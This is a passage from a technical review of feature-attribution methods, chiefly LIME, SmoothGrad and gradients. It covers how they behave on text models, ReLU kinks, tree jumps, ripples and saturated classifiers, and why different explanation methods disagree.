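A decision tree from Mardaoui and Garreau shows how much this can differ from the effect of removing a single word. The tree outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, so every removal difference is zero. The integral gives 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with default settings and found the same pattern. The three words had large coefficients, with the largest for the word nearest the root of the tree, and the remaining words had coefficients near zero.

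They also studied linear models on TF-IDF scores. A word's TF-IDF score is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare elsewhere, and the software rescales each document's vector of scores to length 1. If the model's slope for word $j$ is $\lambda_j$ and the word's score is $\phi_j$, they find that LIME's coefficient is about $1.36\,\lambda_j\phi_j$ at a very large bandwidth. Deleting the word lowers its score from $\phi_j$ to zero, so this is again the gradient times (input − baseline), multiplied by about 1.36. The factor exceeds 1 because deleting words raises the rescaled scores of the words that remain.

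The value 1.36 comes from replacing the average of $1/\sqrt q$ with 1 divided by the square root of the average $q$. The exact average gives 1.6 at a very large bandwidth and about 1.31 at the package's default. Mardaoui and Garreau derived their formula for a very large bandwidth and were surprised by how well it matched when they tested it at the default. It matched because the error from replacing the average largely cancels the error from assuming a very large bandwidth.

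For nonlinear models, the bandwidth can change the conclusion. In one example, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, on the scale where the default is 0.25. Small bandwidths are also easier to use with text than with images, because samples with only one word deleted are common. For a text with 30 distinct words, each word is the only one deleted in an average of five or six out of 5,000 samples.

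A word is either present or absent, so a small step is possible only after a language model has converted each token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change gradually. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language models, gives the formulas for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients with respect to these embeddings, and reports that integrated gradients gave the most reliable attributions. The points between token embeddings do not correspond to any token, so these derivatives describe the model on inputs that no text can produce.

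The method also needs an embedding that stands for an absent token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the embedding of the mask symbol, which works because its model was trained to fill in masked tokens and so learned to treat the symbol as missing information. Ordinary language models, which predict the next token, have no such symbol. An embedding of all zeros does not represent missing information in these models because it is an unfamiliar input.

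### Surrogates for language models

Removal-based surrogates are now commonly used to find which parts of a prompt led a language model to its answer. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) treat each sentence of the context as an on/off feature. They delete random subsets of sentences, record the probability of the original answer each time, and use the Lasso to fit a linear formula to the log-odds of that probability, weighting all samples equally. Apart from the Lasso's shrinkage, a ContextCite score is therefore a wide-bandwidth LIME score, which is the average effect of deleting a sentence when about half of the others are already missing.

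The ContextCite paper tested its scores on articles, questions and summaries with two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. It measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when the top-ranked sentences were deleted, and whether the scores predicted the effects of deleting random subsets of sentences. With only 32 queries per answer, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative, including removing one sentence at a time and a gradient-based score.

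The comparison with single removals is a comparison between the two bandwidth limits. By definition, no method can beat single removals at finding the one sentence whose deletion matters most. For larger sets of sentences, single removals can miss redundant information, as in the $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ example. They also need a query for every sentence.

The comparison with gradients is less informative because both measures test how well a method predicts the effects of deletions, which the surrogate is fitted to do. The gradient-based score is also crude. It sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries for each token in the sentence, which discards the sign and leaves out the difference between input and baseline. As a result, a sentence that makes the answer *less* likely can get a high score.

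Gradients are faster to compute than surrogates. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports running times for Llama-3.1-8B which imply that a backward pass takes about as long as four forward passes. A gradient therefore takes about as long as five forward passes, compared with 32 for the fastest surrogate. The paper's method, AT2, learns to predict the effects of removal from the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, but after that each explanation takes less time than one forward pass. AT2 consistently beat the same gradient-based score and performed about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each answer.

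Better gradient methods narrow the gap between what a gradient predicts and what happens when tokens are removed. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) differentiates the whole distribution over next tokens, or the model's uncertainty, instead of a single token's score. In token-deletion tests on six language models and two datasets, these versions significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 cases. How well a gradient predicts the effects of removing tokens evidently depends on which output the user differentiates.

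The result also depends on what "off" means. ContextCite deletes the tokens, while AT2 keeps them but blocks the model's attention to them. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares LIME, single removals and a gradient method on six models, and warns that results depend on whether the test deletes tokens or replaces them. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent text, because masking single words often destroys the sentence's meaning. It reports a 34–135% improvement over standard LIME in ROC-AUC, a ranking score where chance is 0.5, and often beats integrated gradients. If those gains are relative, standard LIME scored at most 0.43 on at least one task, which is worse than chance, so part of the improvement reflects how badly word deletion works there.

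*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that commercial interfaces expose neither gradients nor attention weights. Repeated perturbation is very expensive for models that generate long answers, so the number of queries is the main constraint.

### How many queries are enough?

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that a number of samples proportional to $d^7e^{4/\nu^2}$ is enough to bring image coefficients close to their limit. For 60 patches and the default bandwidth, this expression exceeds $10^{40}$, so it is little help in estimating how many samples LIME needs in practice.

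Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, approach the problem from the other side and ask how many queries are *necessary*. Suppose that only $k$ of the $d$ parts matter, and the task is to identify them. There are $\binom dk$ possible answers, so the queries must supply $\log_2\binom dk$ bits of information. If the output is a linear function of $z$ plus Gaussian noise, one query supplies at most about

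$$\tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{\text{variance of the signal}}{\text{variance of the noise}}\Big)$$

bits. Dividing the first number by the second gives a minimum of roughly $k\log_2(d/k)$ queries, up to a constant that depends on the noise. With fewer bits than the task requires, no choice of masks and no method of analysis can identify the parts reliably. (The proof discards a term in the wrong direction, but that term is zero for any method that chooses its masks without knowing the answer.)

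This helps to explain why ContextCite can work with so few queries. One of its examples has 98 sentences and uses 32 queries. Identifying five relevant sentences takes 26 bits. If the signal's variance is ten times the noise's, each query supplies up to 1.7 bits, so at least 15 queries are needed. Identifying individual tokens is much harder. If each sentence has 25 tokens, finding the 125 relevant ones among 2,450 takes about 700 bits, unless the method is designed to select whole sentences.

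Practical methods need more queries than the theoretical minimum. In a simulation with 12 features, two of them relevant, Karakaya and Ercetin compared an exhaustive search over all pairs with the Lasso and ordinary least squares. The search began to succeed close to the minimum, the Lasso needed more queries, and least squares needed the most. They associate LIME with the Lasso, but the LIME package's image module fits all patches with a ridge penalty, so the number of queries it needs is closer to that of least squares and grows in proportion to the number of patches.

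They also varied the number of patches in a photograph of an astronaut, using a simulated model that adds up the brightness of the face. With 300 queries, the explanation was accurate for small numbers of patches, deteriorated at around 150 and collapsed beyond 300. They attribute the collapse to the information limit. But beyond 300 patches, a linear fit also has more unknowns than queries, so the experiment doesn't separate the two possible causes.

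For a real model, most of the "noise" is the part of the output that a linear formula in $z$ cannot match. Karakaya and Ercetin treat this misfit as Gaussian noise, but a deterministic model produces the same misfit every time it is given the same mask, and a different set of queries can avoid it. The $d+1$ queries for single removals give every removal difference exactly, however strongly the patches interact. In the wide-bandwidth average with random masks, those interactions act as noise that LIME can average out only by making more queries.

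## What happens when the model has kinks, jumps or fine ripples?

Continuous LIME avoids the problems that penalties, bins and on/off features cause. Its slopes approach the model's gradient as the sampling width $\sigma$ shrinks, provided the model is smooth. But most neural networks have kinks, decision trees jump from one output to another, and a model's output can ripple on a scale far too small to matter to its users.

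A model has no gradient at a kink or a jump, so the LIME fit has none to converge to. Between the jumps of a tree model, or where a classifier is almost certain, the fit converges to the gradient, but that gradient is zero or close to it and uninformative. On a ripple, the gradient is correct and may be large, but it only describes how the output changes over steps too small to matter.

### Kinks

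Many neural networks are built from ReLUs. A ReLU computes $\max(0,x)$, so its derivative is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The slope that continuous LIME fits is the average derivative over the samples, which here is the share of samples above zero:

$$\beta=\Psi(x_0/\sigma),$$

where $\Psi$ is the cumulative normal curve. At the kink itself, half the samples lie on each side, so the fit gives ½ at every width.

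Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients for neural networks, must also return a value at the kink. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) notes that TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all return 0, although any number from 0 to 1 is equally defensible. The result also depends on how the programmer writes the function. The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+x$ is zero for every $x$, so adding $s$ times this expression to a ReLU leaves its output unchanged, but the software then returns $s$ as the derivative at 0. LIME's slope stays at ½ because LIME uses only the function's outputs.

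With exact arithmetic, an input would almost never land exactly on a kink. Rounding makes this more common, though it is still unlikely for any single input. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and ran the MNIST collection of handwritten digits through each. Switching the convention from 0 to 1 changed at least one gradient for all of the weight sets with 16-bit numbers, 40% with 32-bit numbers and none with 64-bit numbers. They studied gradients with respect to the weights, but gradients with respect to the inputs pass through the same ReLUs.

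Away from the kink, the fitted slope converges very quickly to the gradient as $\sigma$ shrinks. If the anchor point is at distance $a$ from the kink on the positive side, the slope falls short of the gradient by 16% at $\sigma=a$, by 2.3% at $\sigma=a/2$ and by 0.13% at $\sigma=a/3$. The same percentages hold with many features, because only the noise perpendicular to the kink matters. Applying these figures in practice requires knowing how far away the nearest kink is.

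### How large are the linear pieces?

A ReLU network is linear, with a constant gradient, on each of a huge number of small regions. A region ends where the input $z$ to some neuron's ReLU crosses zero. Inside the region, $z$ is a linear function of the network's input, so a point's distance to that boundary is $|z|/\|\nabla z\|$. The smallest of these distances over all neurons is the distance to the nearest kink.

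In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) computed it for all 10,000 MNIST test digits, using a network with four hidden layers of 300 neurons. They also trained versions with an extra term in the objective that pushes kinks away from the data. Distances are measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Largest | Regions containing the test digits |
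|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98% | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| Mild push | 98% | 0.0037 | 0.0092 | 0.0182 | 0.107 | 9,986 |
| Strong push | 97% | 0.0125 | 0.0297 | 0.0604 | 0.435 | 8,523 |

With standard training, no two digits shared a region. Changing one pixel by one grey level, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the image by 0.0039, which is more than six times the median distance to a kink. If kinks lie at random distances with this median, the sampling width must be about 0.0001 to keep 95% of the samples in the anchor point's own region. *SmoothGrad* recommends noise of 10–20% of the pixel range for images, which is roughly a thousand times that width.

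In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found that the average distance to the nearest kink in networks of this type stayed between 0.4/n and 1.5/n throughout training, where n is the number of neurons. For 1,200 neurons that is 0.0003 to 0.0013, in line with the median in the table. If this held for a network with a million ReLUs, the distance would be around a millionth. LIME could not then sample within one region using 32-bit numbers, because the rounding errors would be about as large as the changes in output being measured.

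The distances also change during training. Hanin and Rolnick saw them grow at first and then shrink over 20 epochs. Much longer training may make them grow again. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, review experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of regions near the data fell sharply late in training. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) cites the finding that the regions migrate towards the decision boundary. The fit would then match the gradient at a larger width, but the gradient would be small, because networks that lose regions near the data also become nearly constant there.

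A cloud that covers many regions can still give a slope close to the gradient, because neighbouring regions may have similar slopes. Suppose a network approximates $x^2$ with straight pieces 0.01 long. Its slope then never differs from $2x$ by more than 0.01, and a symmetric cloud spanning dozens of pieces gives nearly the gradient.

Lee and colleagues tested how much the gradient changes in a larger network, a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs. They moved each photograph to random points within about eight grey levels per pixel and measured the L1 distance between the old and new gradients. The average change had a median of 777, about 70% of the 1,118 measured for the worst change a search could find. Yet the steps found by the search altered the predicted label for only 42 of 1,024 photographs, so the gradient was evidently much less stable than the prediction it was supposed to explain.

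### Jumps

A model with a jump might output 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, with the threshold at distance $a$ from the anchor point. Its gradient is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist.

The fitted slope is the covariance of the noise $Z$ with the output, divided by $\sigma^2$. Only samples beyond the threshold contribute to the covariance, so

$$\beta=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int_a^\infty z\,p(z)\,dz=p(a)=\frac{\varphi(a/\sigma)}{\sigma},$$

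where $p$ is the density of the noise and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The slope is simply the height of the sampling density at the jump.

| Sampling width $\sigma$ | LIME, jump at distance 0.5 | LIME, at the jump | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 4.0 | 0 |

For an anchor point at distance $a$ from the jump, the slope peaks at $0.24/a$ when $\sigma=a$ and falls to zero as the cloud shrinks. At the jump itself, the slope is $0.40/\sigma$, which grows without limit as the cloud shrinks. The slope doesn't converge to a value that describes the jump in either case.

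On a step function, SmoothGrad returns 0 at every width because every sample has gradient 0. The equivalence theorem does not cover steps, and only LIME's slope is the gradient of the blurred model.

Robotics researchers met the same problem when optimising motions that involve contact. A ball that just clears a wall lands far away, but one thrown slightly lower hits the wall, so the distance jumps. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) proves that the average of sampled gradients of such a function almost surely differs from the gradient of the smoothed function. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, add that the error can't be detected from the samples. The sampled gradients are all exactly 0, so their variance is also 0 and the wrong estimate looks certain.

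Making the jump continuous does not necessarily help. If the jump is replaced with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, with the anchor point in the middle and $\sigma=1$, the theorem applies and both methods have the same average, 0.40. But only one sample in 2,500 lands on the ramp, where the gradient is 1,000. With 100 samples, SmoothGrad returns exactly 0 in 96% of runs and usually 10 in the rest. Continuous LIME returns 0.40, give or take 0.03. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". They recommend combining the two kinds of estimate, with a safeguard against trusting gradients just because they agree.

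Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their experiments, where SmoothGrad needed fewer samples than continuous LIME. Their networks used a smooth activation function and had no such steep ramps.

### Trees, forests and bare labels

A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, and so does the output of a random forest, which averages many trees. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that integrated gradients are therefore zero for a forest as well. If the forest outputs 0.9 at the anchor point and 0.2 at the baseline, integrated gradients should add up to 0.7, but they add up to 0.

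Continuous LIME does better, provided the cloud is wide enough. For a tree or forest that depends on one feature, the slope adds up the contributions of all the jumps:

$$\beta=\sum_k h_k\,p(t_k-x_0),$$

where $h_k$ is the height of the jump at threshold $t_k$. Suppose a forest's output rises by 0.05 at ages 30, 35, 40 and so on, in both directions. Over decades, this is a slope of 0.01 per year.

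| Sampling width (years) | Slope for a customer midway between two thresholds | Slope for a customer at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0000 | 0.0399 |
| 1.25 | 0.0043 | 0.0160 |
| 2.5 | 0.0099 | 0.0101 |

When the width is at least half the spacing between thresholds, the fitted slope is within about 1.5% of the overall trend, wherever the customer falls between thresholds. At smaller widths, the slope depends on the customer's position, and for almost every customer it falls to zero as the width shrinks. This is why Gaudel and colleagues suggest a wider neighbourhood for such models. In a real forest, the thresholds are unevenly spaced and the jumps differ in height, so no single width is right for all its features.

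Some services return only a label, such as "approved" or "refused". If the boundary between the two labels is flat, the model is a step function along the direction perpendicular to it, and continuous LIME returns a vector in exactly that direction, with length $\varphi(a/\sigma)/\sigma$. So the ratios between the coefficients correctly describe the boundary's orientation, even though the label has no gradient.

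The length of LIME's coefficient vector depends on how far the applicant is from the boundary, so users can't compare it across applicants. LIME also needs samples on both sides of the boundary. When the boundary is $3\sigma$ away, about seven of 5,000 samples cross it. At $5\sigma$, almost certainly none will, and every coefficient will then be zero.

### Ripples

A model can be perfectly smooth and still have a misleading gradient. Take

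$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01, and a plot of the function from 0 to 1 looks like a straight line. But the derivative is $1+10\cos(1000x)$, which is 11 at 0 and $-9$ at 0.00314, half a ripple later.

To see what the fit gives, we need the average of $\cos(kZ)$ over Gaussian noise, which is $\exp(-k^2\sigma^2/2)$. Blurring therefore multiplies the ripple's slope by this factor and leaves the slope of the straight line alone. With $k=1000$, the fit at 0 gives:

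| Sampling width $\sigma$ | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10.95 |
| 0.001 | 7.07 |
| 0.002 | 2.35 |
| 0.003 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 |

The limit exists, and LIME reaches it. However, the slope of 1 is more useful for predicting the effect of raising $x$ by 0.1, since the output then rises by 0.1, give or take 0.01.

SmoothGrad has the same average as LIME but needs far more samples to estimate it accurately. Its individual gradients range from $-9$ to 11, so with 50 samples at $\sigma=0.1$ the result is typically off by about 1. In LIME's fit, the ripple adds only a small error to the outputs, so the slope is typically off by about 0.01. In general, the ripple causes $k\sigma$ times as much sampling error in SmoothGrad as in LIME, which is a factor of 100 here.

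The width determines how much each ripple affects the explanation. The factor is 0.007 for a ripple with a wavelength of $2\sigma$, 0.45 for $5\sigma$ and 0.82 for $10\sigma$. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) therefore describes methods that average over perturbations as low-pass filters, which keep slow variation and remove fast variation.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) calls SmoothGrad a *band-pass* filter because it compares the explanation with the model. Relative to the gradient, SmoothGrad is a low-pass filter. Differentiation multiplies a ripple by $k$, which amplifies fast variation, and the blurring then removes the fastest. A ripple of height $A$ contributes at most $Ak\exp(-k^2\sigma^2/2)$ to the slope. This is largest at $k=1/\sigma$, a wavelength of about $6.3\sigma$, where it equals $0.61A/\sigma$.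 At $\sigma=0.1$, a ripple of height 0.01 can therefore change the slope by at most about 0.06, whatever its wavelength.

The same paper warns that an explanation from a single band can mislead, and that changing the settings can produce contradictory explanations. For example, adding a slower wave to the line gives $x+0.5\sin(5x)$, where the fitted slope at 0 is 3.5 for a very narrow cloud and 1.0 at $\sigma=1$. Neither slope is an artefact, because the wave moves the output by up to 0.5, and a user might well care about that.

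### Do ripples explain noisy saliency maps?

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad because they suspected that image classifiers ripple in this way. They added a little noise to a photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value, and followed the straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The two images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. But the partial derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

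The step was invisible, but noise of this size has a total length of about 5 in a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. That is thousands of times the distance to the nearest kink in the MNIST network above, so the path probably crossed a great many kinks.

Smilkov and colleagues offered this as a conjecture. They allowed that scattered pixels might matter to the network, in which case a noisy map would be accurate. They had no correct answer to compare the smoothed maps with, so they judged them by eye, and a clearer picture is not evidence that an explanation is right. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* notes that smoothing may move the explanation away from the original model.

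A saliency map can also look noisy when the model has no ripples. Graininess is variation in the gradient from pixel to pixel, while a ripple is a change in the gradient as the input moves. For example, a linear model whose weights alternate in sign between neighbouring pixels, like a chessboard, has a grainy map. Its gradient is the same at every input, so SmoothGrad and continuous LIME return that same grainy map at any width.

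*Saliency strikes back* (2023) traces much of the graininess to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window and so sends the gradient back through a single position. Networks that average over the window had much less of it. Filtering the fine detail out of the gradient map also did little harm to the gradient's predictions of how the output changes. However, filtering the map is a different operation from averaging over noisy inputs, so this result is not evidence that averaging would also do little harm.

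### Saturation

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and then squashes the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1. With two classes, the probability is $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between the scores, also called the log-odds. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,\nabla s.$$

The factor is 0.25 at $s=0$ but only 0.0003 at $s=8$, where the classifier is 99.97% sure. The gradient of the probability is almost zero there, even if the score responds strongly to the features.

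At a single point, the gradients of the probability and the log-odds differ only in scale, so they rank the features identically. Rescaling a saturated gradient map for display hides this difference.

With a cloud of fixed width, the choice can change the ranking. Consider the score

$$s=8+x_1-20\max(0,\,-1-x_2)$$

at the anchor point $(0,0)$. Near this point only $x_1$ affects the score, but if $x_2$ falls below $-1$ the score collapses. Continuous LIME at $\sigma=0.5$ gives:

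| Output explained | Coefficient of $x_1$ | Coefficient of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score $s$ | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Probability $p$ | 0.0013 | 0.018 |

$x_1$ ranks first in the explanation of the score, but in the explanation of the probability, $x_2$ is about 14 times as important as $x_1$. Only 2% of the samples have $x_2$ below $-1$, but they determine most of the probability's explanation because the probability hardly changes anywhere else. Fitting a confident classifier's probability mainly shows what could overturn the prediction, while fitting its score shows what adds to its confidence. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the two explanations become proportional again, and both leave out $x_2$.

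With several classes, a class's raw score is not a safe substitute for the log-odds of its probability. Suppose one class has the score $5x_1+3x_2$ and the only other class has $3x_2$. The gradient of the first score is $(5,3)$, so $x_2$ appears to matter. But raising $x_2$ raises both scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the gradient of the log-odds is $(5,0)$. A user who sees all the probabilities can compute the log-odds as $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ without access to the network's internals.

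This works only if the service returns enough digits. If it rounds probabilities to two decimals, every score above about 5.3 appears as 1.00, so the log-odds computed from it are infinite. Even an unrounded 32-bit probability becomes exactly 1 at a score of about 17. If all the samples have scores that high, LIME's coefficients for the probability are exactly zero, however steeply the score changes.

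## When the two disagree, which describes the model better?

At the anchor point $(0.1,\,2)$, the model $f=5x_1+x_2$ has gradient $(5,1)$, which ranks the first feature higher. LIME with on/off features and a baseline of zero gives $(0.5,\,2)$, which ranks the second feature higher. Both explanations are exactly right, because raising each feature by 0.1 changes the output by 0.5 and 0.1 respectively, while setting each to zero changes it by 0.5 and 2.

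A disagreement like this one is not evidence against either method. Which explanation is better depends mostly on which input changes the user has in mind, but also on how noisy LIME's coefficients are and how complicated the model is.

### How often explanations disagree, and why

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

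Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement and applied them to LIME, kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. For a neural network trained on the Compas data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6. (For images they did not compare LIME with gradients, because LIME scores patches and gradients score pixels.)

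Some of the measures overstate how much two explanations agree. For example, the Compas data have seven features, and one measure is the share of the top five features that two explanations have in common. Two random rankings would share 71% on average, and no two rankings can share less than 60%.

Units alone can cause strong disagreement. The gradient and gradient × input use the same derivative at the same point, without sampling, yet they consistently disagreed on the Compas data. The gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed well with integrated gradients, so the methods grouped more by units than by where they take the derivative.

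Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, also trace most disagreement to how methods measure effects rather than to their quality. In their example, the target is $X_1+X_2+X_3^2+X_4$ plus noise, and $X_2$ averages 2. If a network learns this formula perfectly and the anchor point has $X_2=2$, the attribution for $X_2$ is 1 by the gradient, 2 by gradient × input, and 0 by integrated gradients from the average input, and all three values are correct.

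Disagreement can also come from *scale*, the size of the neighbourhood. For $x+0.5\sin(5x)$ at 0, the slope was 3.5 in a very narrow neighbourhood and 1.0 in a wide one. But scale cannot explain everything Krishna and colleagues found, because the methods also disagreed about logistic regressions, where averaging the gradient over a wider neighbourhood cannot change the ranking.

The remaining cause is sampling error. Krishna and colleagues kept it small by using very large samples, but ordinary users may use smaller ones. When Patel ran LIME twice on the same census records, the median rank correlation between the runs was 0.944. In *ECSEL* (2026), the average correlation among five runs on one input near a neural network's decision boundary was 0.785. If LIME and a gradient differ by that much, the difference could be mostly noise.

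The two can also agree very closely. The *ECSEL* classifier is an explicit formula built from powers of the features, so its sensitivities can be calculated exactly. Over 200 test cases, their ranking had an average correlation of 0.997 with LIME's, and the signs matched for all major features. Agreement was weaker for neural networks.

Practitioners have little basis for choosing between conflicting explanations. In a follow-up study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanations agree. This changes the model, so it can't show which explanation was right about the original. *GRANITE* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and looks for regions of the feature space where explanations agree.

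### Eight methods as one kind of fit

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, traced the disagreement to two choices. They showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear function $g$ to the model by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is a random perturbation and $\ell$ is a loss, a measure of how badly $g$ matches $f$ at the perturbed input. The methods differ only in the perturbations and the loss.

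| Method | Perturbed inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous LIME | anchor point plus Gaussian noise of width σ | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | anchor point plus Gaussian noise of width σ | gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | the same, as σ goes to zero | gradient matching |
| On/off LIME | anchor point with random features set to zero, weighted by a kernel | squared error |

Of the other four methods, kernel SHAP and removal differences also switch features off, while integrated gradients and gradient × input scale the input towards zero.

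Squared error compares outputs. Gradient matching compares slopes:

$$\ell=\|\nabla f(x_0+\xi)-w\|^2,$$

where $w$ is the vector of the linear function's slopes. The $w$ with the smallest average squared distance to a set of vectors is their mean, so gradient matching returns exactly the SmoothGrad average for the same draws. With Gaussian noise and unlimited samples, squared error gives the same $w$, by the equivalence between continuous LIME and SmoothGrad.

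With other noise, the two losses give different slopes. In the earlier example of $x^3$ at 1 with samples uniform on $[0,2]$, the slope is 3.6 for squared error and 4 for gradient matching. The line with slope 3.6 predicts the outputs slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.82 against 0.88. The slope of 4 is slightly closer to the derivatives, with a mean squared error of 12.80 against 12.96. The slope of 3.6 is therefore the better choice for predicting outputs, even though 4 is the true average gradient.

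The framework leaves out LIME's default for tables, which groups feature values into bins. Strictly speaking, it doesn't fit on/off LIME well either, because Han and colleagues require the model and the surrogate to take the same inputs. They acknowledge that a surrogate with binary inputs is not a true approximation of a model with continuous ones.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation is accurate on every neighbourhood. Let $d(f,\mathcal G)$ be the smallest worst-case error, over all possible inputs, that a linear function can achieve when approximating $f$. If an explanation has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

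The proof takes the input $x_{\text{adv}}$ where the explanation's error is largest, and uses the straight line from the anchor point to $x_{\text{adv}}$ as the new neighbourhood. The error at the far end of this line is the explanation's largest error anywhere, so it is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$, the smallest worst-case error any linear function can have.

The theorem can guarantee a large error without counting against an explanation of small changes. Suppose the model is $x^2$ for inputs between 0 and 10, the anchor point is 1, and we measure absolute error. The tangent line $2x-1$ is off by at most 0.01 for changes of up to 0.1. Every straight line is off by at least 12.5 somewhere between 0 and 10, so the theorem guarantees a neighbourhood where the tangent is off by at least that much. The proof uses the interval from 1 to 10, and the tangent's error at 10 is 81, but that error is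 irrelevant to a user interested only in changes of 0.1.

The theorem also measures an explanation's error on a neighbourhood at the worst point. If a model is linear apart from one narrow spike, the explanation may be nearly perfect on almost all of a neighbourhood that the theorem counts as bad. The theorem therefore rules out an explanation that is accurate everywhere, but it doesn't show that a method fails on the neighbourhood it was built for. Han and colleagues recommend specifying the neighbourhood first, since there is no best explanation without one.

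### Can the method recover a linear model?

Han and colleagues propose a sanity check for choosing between methods. If the model is linear, a method should recover it under some setting of the method's noise. Continuous LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient pass because they return the weights $w$. On/off LIME and integrated gradients fail because they return each weight times the input's value, as in the opening example. Han and colleagues therefore recommend additive-noise methods for continuous features and on/off methods for binary ones.

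On/off LIME fails this check mainly because its surrogate takes the switches as input. Han and colleagues note that the surrogate would return $w$ if it took the perturbed feature values instead. A reader who knows the input can also recover each weight by dividing the coefficient by the feature's value, unless that value is zero.

On/off LIME can miss a non-linear model's local sensitivity to a feature. For example, $\sin(\pi x)$ is 0 both at $x=1$, where the feature is on, and at $x=0$, where it is off, so LIME assigns the feature no importance, although the derivative at $x=1$ is $-\pi$.

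The three experiments used two datasets: 2,938 World Health Organization records for predicting life expectancy (20 features) and 9,871 applications for home-equity credit (24 features). The models trained on each dataset were a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, and their predictions were explained at 100 random test points.

The first experiment compared seven existing methods with the framework's corresponding fits. For a life-expectancy network with three hidden layers, each method was closest to its own counterpart. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient formed one group, and LIME formed another with kernel SHAP, removal differences, integrated gradients and gradient × input.

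In the second experiment, the model was a linear regression. SmoothGrad and the gradient recovered its weights, and the other methods recovered the weights times the input. A logistic regression on the credit data gave similar results.

Han and colleagues tested predictions in the third experiment by taking the features that each method ranked lowest and either setting them to zero or adding Gaussian noise. If a ranking is good, these changes should have little effect on the model's output. LIME and the methods grouped with it did best with zeroed features, and SmoothGrad and the gradient did best with added noise. Tests on the highest-ranked features gave results consistent with these.

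This result is weaker support for the theorem than it looks. For a linear model it follows almost by definition, because setting a feature to zero changes the output by the weight times the input, while adding noise changes it in proportion to the weight alone. The life-expectancy networks were probably close to linear, since their test errors were about $8.2\times10^{-5}$, compared with $9.8\times10^{-5}$ for plain linear regression. The experiment mostly shows how much the choice of test matters, because evaluating explanations by deleting features already favours LIME over the gradient.

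### The case for the gradient

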